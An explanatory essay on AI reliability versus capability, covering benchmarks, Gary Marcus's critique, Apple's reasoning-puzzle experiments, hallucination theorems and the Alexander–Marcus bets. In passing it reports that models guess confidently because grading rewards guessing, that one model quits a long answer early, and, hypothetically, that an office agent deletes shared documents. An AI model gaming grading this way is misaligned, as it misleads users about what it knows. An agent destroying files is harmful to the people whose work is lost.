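# Can capable AI be built without making machine learning reliable?

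## What reliability and capability mean, and what is in dispute

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. The best-known products of machine learning are large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text and now prove theorems, write software and carry out office tasks. They also get easy things wrong, and neither their makers nor their users can predict with much confidence which ones. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think it shows that present methods will never lead to general intelligence, while others expect the errors to gradually disappear or people to tolerate them.

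GPT-6.2 Astra shows both sides. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends the model for "your hardest projects", and its work in mathematics supports that recommendation. *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Astra wrote the first computer-checked proof of Agata Smoktunowicz's gap theorem, a 2006 result about how fast certain layered algebraic systems can grow. According to the theorem, a standard measure of their growth cannot fall strictly between 2 and 3. The published argument led to a dead end, and Astra found its own way to prove the theorem.

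*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports how 18 models did on a Google DeepMind test of elementary skills, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, or naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 prompts form 136 families, each made up of a question and three close variants, and the strictest score credits a model only for being consistently right across a family. Astra came top with 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), so the best model tested made at least one error in roughly one family in thirteen.

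Kelly and colleagues admitted a seed question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The exam therefore targets known weak spots, and the 7.6% figure does not estimate how often Astra fails easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, also finds that Astra has great trouble working out what the user wanted, though this judgement rests more on users' reports than on measurement. Researchers call the general pattern "jagged intelligence", which Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, explains as a jagged boundary between what AI can and cannot do.

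### Capability and the four parts of reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Developers usually report it as an average success rate on a set of test tasks, but even a low rate can be significant. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open mathematical problems that it had put to a model, a yield of about 9%. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. A 9% yield would be unacceptable in bookkeeping, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, wonder whether the day of the release was the biggest in the history of mathematics. A low success rate can be enough in mathematics because a proof needs to be found only once and failed attempts harm nobody.

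Kelly and colleagues describe capability as a ceiling and reliability as a floor. A tester runs a task *k* times and gives credit on the ceiling measure if at least one attempt succeeds, but on the floor measure only if all *k* do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the ceiling is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and the floor is *p*^*k*. For a model that is right 90% of the time, four attempts give a ceiling of 99.99% and a floor of about 66%. The top five models on the DeepMind exam got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. On the family versions of the two measures, they reached 100% for the ceiling but averaged 85.8% for the floor.

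Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how bad its failures are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), drew these four parts from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and applied them to agents. Agents are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools to finish a task.

Consistency means getting the same result when the same task runs again. An airline's customer-service agent is inconsistent if it approves a refund on three attempts out of five and refuses the identical request on the other two. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) gives a simpler example, in which a chatbot given the same sum a hundred times gets it right most of the time but not always. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share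 of attempts that succeed, and then average over tasks. The refund agent, with *p* at 0.6, scores 0.04 out of 1. An agent that wrongly refused the refund every time would score a perfect 1, so the score is of little use without the success rate. Consistency is also unwanted in some uses, such as brainstorming, where a tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless.

A system is robust if it maintains its performance when the wording, tools or conditions change. For example, an AI travel agent might book the right flight when a customer asks for "Friday morning", but search the wrong date and book the wrong flight when a colleague asks for "Friday AM". It might also fail when an airline's database starts returning its columns in a different order.

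Predictability is how well one can tell beforehand, or from the system's stated confidence, when it will fail. Suppose a programming team lets an AI reviewer block any code change in which it is more than 85% confident of having found a bug. If the reviewer's 90%-confident verdicts are right only 55% of the time, the team will hold up many sound changes. Predictability also requires more than calibration, the statistical term for a match between stated confidence and actual success rate. A reviewer that reported 70% confidence in every verdict and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help the team choose which verdicts to trust. Some tests now encourage systems not to answer when they are likely to be wrong. First Proof (2026), which sets AI systems research problems in mathematics, introduced negative marks in its latest round so that a wrong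 answer would score lower than no answer.

The remaining part of reliability is how severe the failures are. Two agents manage files for an office, and each completes 80% of its tasks. When the first fails, it puts a folder in the wrong place, and somebody moves it back in a few seconds. The second has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Rabanser and colleagues call this dimension "safety", in a narrow sense that leaves aside whether a system has the right goals.

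### Averages, worst cases and nines

The two file-managing agents have the same average performance but differ in worst-case performance, which is how a system does on its rarest and hardest inputs. An average can hide this difference, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% still has an excellent average. For that reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep severity out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate hard limit.

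Engineers who care about rare failures measure reliability in nines. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three; in general, the number of nines is −log₁₀ of the failure rate. These small differences in percentage are large in practice. A company that handles 10,000 requests a day will have 1,000 failures a day at one nine, 100 at two, ten at three, and one every ten days at five. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is nine nines when counted per hour.

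In *New Paper*, their account of the study for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that AI systems acting alone where the stakes are high need three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%). At that level, they think, it would no longer matter that the few remaining failures were unpredictable. They also expect each further nine to be about as hard to gain as the one before, so that going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. They offer both claims as judgements. Even verifying this level of reliability takes many trials. A tester who sees no failure in 3,000 independent trials can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Verifying five nines with the same confidence would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

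### Two agents that succeed nine times in ten

Well below that level, the pattern of failures matters as much as their number. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 customer requests a month and get 900 right. The steady agent always fails on the same known tenth, such as group bookings, while the erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing on any request. Their success rates are the same, but on the consistency score above the steady agent gets 1 and the erratic one 0.64.

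Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to handle a request from scratch and three minutes to check an agent's answer. Without an agent, the month's work takes about 167 hours. With the steady agent, the office sends the 100 group bookings to the clerk and leaves the other 900 to the agent, so the clerk works 17 hours. With the erratic agent, nobody knows where the 100 errors are, so the clerk has to check all 1,000 answers and redo the bad ones, which takes 67 hours. If checking took nine minutes, the erratic agent would save no time at all. If the office skipped the checking, it would send out 100 wrong answers a month.

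The steady agent's advantage depends on the office knowing its weak spot. Until somebody found it, the office would be little better off than with the erratic agent. Erratic failure is preferable when the office has a cheap and dependable verifier, meaning a test, proof checker, second model or person that accepts or rejects each answer. The erratic agent can then retry whenever an answer is rejected. If the attempts are independent, about ten of its 100 failures remain after a second attempt and about one after a third. The steady agent would still fail on group bookings however many times it retried. Much of the recent success in mathematics comes from retrying in this way, with a proof checker rejecting the bad attempts.

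### Assistance and automation

Assistance means that a person checks a system's output before it takes effect, while automation means that the output takes effect unchecked. Rabanser and colleagues, who call assistance "augmentation", use the distinction to explain why programmers widely adopted AI coding tools that still made many mistakes. A bad suggestion is a mere annoyance because the programmer can delete it. Nobody checks a customer-service chatbot's output, so a mistaken refund is issued immediately. They think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest could be a good assistant and still be unfit to work alone.

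So the same model can be reliable enough for one use but not for another. Assistance can also become automation without anyone deciding on it, when a reviewer stops reading what he approves. A good automatic verifier can make unattended work acceptable, but few fields have one. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, calls pure mathematics the best possible case for AI agents, because the statement of a theorem already specifies exactly what counts as success. In most other fields somebody has to write that specification, and Kruer argues that writing it can take more work than doing the job.

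### What the definition of AGI decides

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ on whether this includes matching people's reliability, and much of the dispute depends on that difference. If a system counts as AGI once it can do what people do at least some of the time, occasional errors on simple tasks hardly matter. If it must also do those things as dependably as a competent person, then no unreliable system is AGI, whatever else it can do, and the claim that AGI requires reliability is true by definition. Two people could therefore agree on every test score and forecast and still disagree about whether AGI is near.

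Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe reliability as one of several barriers to AGI. This could mean that reliability is part of the definition of AGI, or that a system that fails too often will never get through the long and varied work that people do. Evidence can support or undermine only the second claim, which is about cause.

"Human reliability" is a loose standard. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) discusses ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks on which five human volunteers got 89.1% right, just short of one "nine" of reliability (90%). The best model scored 13.3% in September 2025 and 66.7% a year later. A definition that uses human reliability has to specify which people, which task, and whether they get a second look.

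### Three questions and four positions

People who argue about unreliable AI are often answering different questions. One is whether an unreliable system can be highly capable, and the evidence shows that it can, at least in mathematics. First Proof gave GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model, ten research problems and 24 hours to work on them without human help. It answered seven correctly. Kruer, a sceptic, accepts the mathematical results but disputes how far they apply to other work.

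Whether current methods can become reliable is a separate question. The answer depends on what further training and engineering will do, so a list of today's mistakes cannot settle it. The clock-reading scores show that one simple failure is quickly becoming less common, but they do not show that every failure will.

Another question is whether people will use unreliable systems, which depends on prices, liability and the alternatives as much as on the technology. Kruer points out that software firms still hire engineers who would score far below the models on the usual tests, and takes this as a sign that the models cannot work on their own. But he describes those engineers as supervising the models, so the firms are using unreliable systems even though they have not replaced their staff.

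There are four main positions on these questions. The first is that a model which fails at simple tasks lacks something general intelligence needs, and that more of the same training will not supply it. The second is that such failures are temporary and will disappear as models improve. The third is that AI cannot replace people at their work until it is as reliable as they are, however capable it is at its best. The fourth is that companies and governments will build and use faulty systems wherever these are useful enough, as they have done with buggy software for decades. Only the first two directly contradict each other. The third and fourth could well both be true, since offices could adopt faulty AI widely and still employ people to catch its mistakes.

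## The view that failures on simple tasks reveal a missing ingredient

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, lack something that general intelligence needs. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university, wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019) with him. Their argument depends less on how many mistakes AI makes than on what kind of mistakes they are. It has four steps:

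1. AI systems fail at tasks that are trivial for anyone who understands what the task is about.
2. The failures have a common cause. The systems lack a stable model of the world, meaning a representation of things, rules and causes that stays the same when the wording or the size of a problem changes.
3. More training data changes which examples fail but does not remove the cause.
4. General intelligence therefore needs other methods.

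Some of the best evidence for the first step comes from problems that contain irrelevant details. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, Marcus discusses tests in which Apple researchers reworded school arithmetic problems. Changing the names in a problem could shift a model's results by about 10%. In a harder version, the researchers added an irrelevant remark. One problem asked how many kiwis a boy had picked over three days and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five, although anyone who pictures the fruit knows that small kiwis still count. Marcus and Davis had already described this weakness in *Rebooting AI*, citing a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford misled question-answering programs by adding a distracting sentence to a text.

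Marcus explains such errors by distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the situations it meets in use. He argues that networks generalise within the range of their training examples and tend to break down outside it. His *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* traces the argument to a 1998 paper. In one of his early experiments, a network learned to copy binary numbers from examples that all ended in 0. When it received a number ending in 1, it changed the last digit to 0, because no example had trained it to put a 1 there. A person would have picked up the rule "copy the number" and applied it to any number. Seven-month-old infants passed a comparable test in a 1999 experiment by Marcus and colleagues. After hearing made-up sentences such as "ga ti ga", they could tell that pattern from a different one, even when both used new syllables.

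As a remedy, Marcus proposes "neurosymbolic" AI, which joins neural networks to the older symbolic methods of logic, computer code and databases of facts. In a symbolic program, a rule such as "carry the one" works for numbers of any length. He thinks these hybrids may prove far more valuable than today's systems, because only AI that people can trust will reach the largest markets.

The claim about training data is harder to test. In an essay for Fortune (2025), Marcus cited industry leaks from late 2024 as the first signs that adding data and computing power might be reaching its limits. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) allows a more direct check. It tests models on 149 altered versions of familiar logic puzzles, so a model that recites the well-known answer will often be wrong. OpenAI's o3 got 60% right and its older GPT-4o got 30%. The newer model solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o had missed and missed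 three that GPT-4o had solved, so progress did not merely shift the failures to different puzzles. Anthropic's models fit Marcus's claim better. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had missed, but missed 25 that the older model had solved.

### Apple's puzzle experiments

The argument's most famous evidence came in June 2025 from another Apple paper. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer, on four puzzles whose size could be raised step by step. A simulator checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023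 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

The team compared reasoning and ordinary versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with a limit of up to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. As they neared that size, the reasoning models wrote out less of their reasoning, although most were well below the token limit. They still failed at about the same size when they were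 given the solution as a step-by-step algorithm.

Marcus considered this devastating. He noted that Claude solved the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi less than 80% of the time and the eight-disk version almost never, although Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957. He concluded that the chances of such models reaching AGI seemed "truly remote". In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus adds that users cannot tell from small tests where a model will break down, because it can succeed with six disks, giving an "illusion of mastery", and then fail by eight.

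### Output limits, impossible puzzles and code

The most widely shared reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors, an admission Marcus emphasized in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But one of its objections was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat with three seats, and Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had counted these impossible puzzles as failures. They have since dropped them, but point out that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings.

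Another objection is that the answers were too long to write down. Lawsen calculates that at ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks. That limit explains failures on the largest puzzles, and Apple's team removed the cases above 12 disks. But the models were already failing at eight disks. Lawsen suggests the models were cutting their answers short, and quotes one that broke off with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

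Several results count against this explanation for the eight-disk puzzle. In Apple's data the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255, long before the models could run out of room. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with up to eight disks and 30,000 tokens, and no answer hit the limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and its success rate still dropped sharply at around eight disks. When two copies of the model worked on the puzzle together, they began to struggle at four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

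A small, constant chance of error on each move doesn't explain the results either. If that chance were one in 40, the first error would come at about move 40 on average, but the model would solve the 31-move puzzle only 46% of the time. Claude solved it almost every time, so its errors became more frequent as the puzzle grew, as Marcus's account predicts.

For River Crossing, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini only solvable versions, and it reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, which takes almost 200 crossings. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can ferry each of the others across and come back. Gemini also had little trouble with two-seat boats, the kind Apple had used for its three-pair puzzle. It struggled with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat, where very few sequences of moves are legal. So Gemini had difficulty searching for a solution in River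 Crossing, but in the Tower of Hanoi it had difficulty carrying out a known procedure for a long time. These look like two separate weaknesses, and the argument for a common cause works only if they are the same one.

When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, nearly all the answers were correct, though there were few trials. Marcus calls such solutions "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", since code is symbolic, and adds that a model can retrieve code from the web without understanding the puzzle. Apple's team compares the test to a mathematics exam that bans calculators so the teacher can see whether the student understands. That is a fair reason to ban tools when testing understanding. But on the question of what AI can do, the researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, makes the better point when he asks why anyone should judge the language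 model apart from the tools that come with it.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Some theorists have tried to prove that one kind of failure, hallucination, can never disappear. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computable function *h* and the truth as another computable function *f*, which gives the right answer to every question. The model hallucinates if *h*(*s*) differs from *f*(*s*) for some question *s*. The proof works by diagonalisation, as *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. If a program can list all the models of some class as *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on, and all questions as *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on, one can choose *f* so that *f*(*s*₁) differs from *h*₁(*s*₁), *f*(*s*₂) from *h*₂(*s*₂), and so on. Every model in the class is then wrong about at least one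 question.

This proves that no model can be right about every question whatever the truth is. The theorem gives no error rate, and the errors may be on questions nobody would ask, since the proof constructs *f* purely to contradict the models. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes the same point in its title, as a model could be wrong about infinitely many questions that almost never come up. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever *f* gives some other answer. The proof covers every computable system, including neurosymbolic ones, so it gives no reason to prefer Marcus's methods to the present ones.

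Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove something closer to practice. Their theorem concerns base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, on a large body of text. The idea is that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. In its simplest form, the theorem is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

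Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is its error rate when it judges whether statements are valid. That rate is measured on an even mix of true and false statements, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|. V and E are the sets of valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text gives no clue to somebody's birthday, the model can judge dates no better than chance, so err_iiv is close to one half and almost every date it produces will be wrong. By a related theorem, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts seen only once indicates how many others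 the data left out.

The 2024 version of this theory, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, oddly defined a fact as any statement that can occur in the source of the training documents. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, by this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true sentence that isn't in Wikipedia, and a correct new theorem would also count as a hallucination. The 2025 version avoids this problem by starting from a set of errors.

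The 2025 theorem matters only while δ is small. Ordinary training on text keeps δ small, but a finished product need not. Kalai and colleagues observe that a database of questions and answers, connected to a calculator and programmed to reply "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. They argue that models keep guessing because the usual tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average and "I don't know" scores nothing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* at 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. First Proof's negative marks work on the same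 principle.

A model that admits ignorance more often is more predictable but can't answer any more questions correctly, so this remedy doesn't address most of Marcus's case. Their account of where errors come from is a stronger objection, because it treats distribution shift as only one cause among several. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three every time, although the right answer is one. Language models receive a word in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. The company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Errors about birthdays, by contrast, come from gaps in the data, and other errors come from false statements in the training text or from problems that no computer could solve in reasonable time.

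### From a wrong answer to a lack of understanding

People fail at simple tasks too, and nobody concludes that they understand nothing. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, and the lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. The error is systematic, even though the viewer understands length. Many people who ride a bicycle, when asked to draw one, run the chain around both wheels, which would make it impossible to steer.

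Marcus concedes that many people also fail at the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which weakens the argument from Apple's puzzles. He replies that machines ought to do better than people, as calculators do, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. But a system that falls short of this higher standard may still have every ingredient that people have. Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author on the Apple paper, told Marcus instead that the models' process was not logical, since they failed even when given the algorithm. That is better evidence, but a person who knows the algorithm can also lose her place at move 40, and giving her the instructions again would not prevent it.

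A stronger argument for a missing ingredient is based on how models reach their answers. In 2026 Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that general intelligence has always meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high test scores do not establish it. Similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they have never seen, but this does not show that they can reason abstractly. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. When there was little evidence, though, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings.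 Such differences are more informative than a failed puzzle because they concern a general habit. But training that rewards guessing could produce the same habit, in which case changing the grading might correct it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also played down AI's first proofs of open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. They wrote that the proofs came mostly from rapid search and recombining known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open only because they were obscure. That view was much harder to maintain by late 2026, after the First Proof results and Astra's own route to the gap theorem. In June 2025 Marcus had quoted with approval a software engineer's remark that language models are "decent solvers of already solved problems". That is now false of AI in mathematics. The point about recombining known techniques is also weak, since human mathematicians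 prove most of their theorems that way.

Models still make elementary mistakes, and even GPT-6.2 Astra made some on Google DeepMind's exam. But the same model is also proving new theorems, so these mistakes don't show that it lacks what hard reasoning requires. Marcus could answer that proof checkers are symbolic programs that supply what the networks lack, much as he did when models solved the Tower of Hanoi with code. If so, he was right about the missing ingredient, but AI companies have added it to the language models they already had, so its absence from the networks is no reason to expect their line of research to stall.

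### Marcus's position in late 2026

In May 2025, The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) described Marcus as believing that generative AI is too flawed to be transformative. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) nevertheless called in September for a public boycott, arguing that the technology is already doing harm and that its makers have no serious plan for the risks. He worries little about human extinction, however.

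In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published in November, Marcus (2026) still holds that language models are unreliable and poor at following instructions, and cites companies that have rehired people after making extravagant claims about AI. He admits that inflated valuations lasted much longer than he had expected. He also allows that "There is an argument that things are improving", but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested. This is weaker than claiming that more training cannot remove the cause of the failures, because progress too slow for investors could still eventually produce the reliable systems he wants.

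## The view that failures disappear as models improve

Marcus's critics answer that the failures he collects do not last. They say that a model gets a trivial question wrong, a newer one gets it right a year or two later, and by then Marcus has found a harder question. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander described this as a cycle in *My Bet* and tested it by giving Marcus's old questions to a new model. He and Marcus argued about the result for years. Alexander also bet a reader that image generators would soon overcome a weakness that many people thought fundamental.

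### Old questions, newer models

Some of the questions dated from January 2020, when Marcus showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, often failed to complete simple passages sensibly. One passage described two trophies on a table, then the addition of another, and ended with "the total number is". GPT-2 continued with "five trophies and I'm like, 'Well, I can live with that, right?'" Marcus took such answers as a sign that it was time to invest in different approaches. Alexander gave nine of the passages that GPT-2 had failed, unchanged, to the latest version of its successor, GPT-3. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. GPT-3 answered that there were three trophies, and that a person who grew up in Hamburg spoke German, where GPT-2 had answered English.

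Marcus and Davis had meanwhile published new failures by the first version of GPT-3. In one passage, a person drinks cranberry juice mixed with a teaspoon of grape juice, and GPT-3 added, "You are now dead." Alexander tried six of these passages on the newer version and scored it 4.5 out of 6. He gave half a mark for a story about a lawyer with stained trousers who considers wearing a bathing suit to court, because the model had the lawyer wear it but added that this was not normally appropriate.

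Alexander allowed that people might have a kind of intelligence that GPT models will never have, as Marcus argued, but concluded that none of these examples had revealed it, because later models kept getting them right. He also didn't think the corrections proved that the models were intelligent. He gave the example of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that restarted the conversation whenever someone typed "Hello". A programmer could fix that flaw without making ELIZA understand anything.

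Some of the failures were doubtful. GPT-3 had a person from Trenton, New Jersey, speak fluent Spanish. Marcus wanted English, but Alexander thought Spanish was the natural guess, since Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English. Surge AI, a company that hires people to rate AI output, gave several of the passages to its raters, and six out of 15 sent the lawyer to court in the bathing suit. Many were obviously joking, which is a problem with using unfinished stories as a test, because the reader can't tell whether to be sensible or amusing. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* retried Marcus's GPT-2 examples as questions to the physicist Stephen Hawking, described to GPT-3 as a very smart man who answers correctly. GPT-3 handled all of them well.

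### Marcus's reply and the trouble with retesting failures

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he thought they still failed in the same general ways, making errors in physical, biological, social and practical reasoning and losing track of objects and people. Davis got the latest GPT-3 to fail on his first try by asking when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. The model reasoned step by step that a new cow takes nine months to be born, and answered nine months.

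Marcus added that OpenAI, which kept its training data secret, might have included the published examples in it. *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) had raised a similar suspicion in March, noting that OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to label data. Alexander had tried to rule this out by pairing each old question with a similar one of his own, and found no sign that OpenAI had done so.

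Davis found a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander had retested only the questions that the old model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not backsliding. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any question of a certain kind correctly, and a critic asks it 100 of them. It will fail about 40. If the same model is asked those 40 again, it will get about 24 right and seem to have learned how to answer most of the questions it failed. But if it were also asked the other 60 again, it would get about 24 of them wrong, so its overall score would still be about 60. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again.

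Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, avoided the problem by rerunning the whole set of tests, including those GPT-3 had passed. GPT-3 passed 45% of 157 tests in 2020, and the 2022 version passed 50% of 80. The newer version gave fewer bizarre answers, but it had also become worse in some respects. For example, when asked how many frogs remain if six are on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

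If the 45% rate held for Alexander's six passages, an unchanged GPT-3 might have got two or three right just by trying again, and four or more about a quarter of the time. That probably overstates the effect, because questions that a model has failed once tend to be harder than average. Even so, a score of 4.5 out of six was weak evidence of progress.

The rerun was also weak evidence against progress. With only 80 questions, chance can easily move a score by five points. The marking was strict, and one sensible answer about a missing soup spoon failed only because it suggested a fork as a substitute. The questions weren't a fair sample of common sense either, because Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, had designed them to be difficult and dropped any that a game running on GPT-3 answered reasonably. They called their own totals "essentially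 meaningless".

In a later retest in 2023, a reader of Alexander's blog gave GPT-4 all 15 passages from his post, and it got every one right. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because a model with an even chance on each passage would get them all right only about once in 33,000 attempts. Training on the passages could explain it, since they were well known by then. However, another user reworded a couple of them and GPT-4 still got them right.

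The failures in Marcus's newer examples also disappeared with a better model. When he asked GPT-4o for a table of American states, it left several out. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* gave the same request to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI was already selling for $20 a month. o1 listed all 50 states and made none of the errors Marcus had found.

### Whether size alone explains the progress

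Alexander originally claimed that increasing a model's size fixes its mistakes, and he defended the claim in a second post with some rough numbers. GPT-2 had about one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training, and GPT-3 had about 100 billion. For the human brain he offered 100 trillion, which he called the irresponsible answer. He argued that GPT-2, which was far smaller than a brain, reasoned badly, and that GPT-3, which was a hundred times larger than GPT-2, reasoned noticeably better. He could not see how Marcus concluded from this that no such system would ever match a brain.

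He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, while GPT-3 got 63%. He argued that she made the same sort of mistakes as GPT-3, but nobody thinks five-year-olds lack a part of the brain that adults have. He thought pattern-matching turns into what Marcus calls a world model when the patterns get deep enough, though his confidence in this was close to 50%.

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that he had offered evidence, not proof, and he and Alexander compared probabilities. Marcus thought it 90% likely that AGI would need a paradigm shift and 80% likely that it would need symbolic methods. Alexander's figures were 60% and 34%. They disagreed much less about the near future. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find lots of failures in GPT-4 within a day, and Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Alexander gave a 66%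 chance that by 2030 some language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might, for example, do better than a ten-year-old.

Later progress doesn't show whether size was enough, because developers also changed their methods. Much of o1's advantage came from extra reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Marcus had promised to admit on video he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was like GPT-3, "just bigger", could watch whole films, discuss the characters' motives and tell people when to laugh. Nobody has built that model. The retests are therefore better evidence that failures disappear as models improve than that greater size alone removes them.

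### The bet on image generators

DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, usually drew the right things but mixed up how they fit together. It might put the lipstick on the astronaut when a user wanted an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Researchers call the ability it lacked compositionality, which means working out a whole from its parts and their arrangement. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most of the problem. A reader called Vitor replied that fixing it would take a real model of the world, and offered to bet.

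Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image generator five prompts:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a key-carrying raven on her shoulder
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, in oils
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- the astronaut and the fox, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, in pixel art

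The generator would make ten images for each of the five prompts. If, for three of the prompts, at least one image was right in every detail, Vitor would owe Alexander $100. Otherwise Alexander would owe Vitor.

These terms favoured Alexander, as Vitor soon realised. The bet measured capability but hardly measured reliability, since a generator that got each scene right only one time in ten would pass a given prompt 65% of the time and win the bet about 77% of the time.

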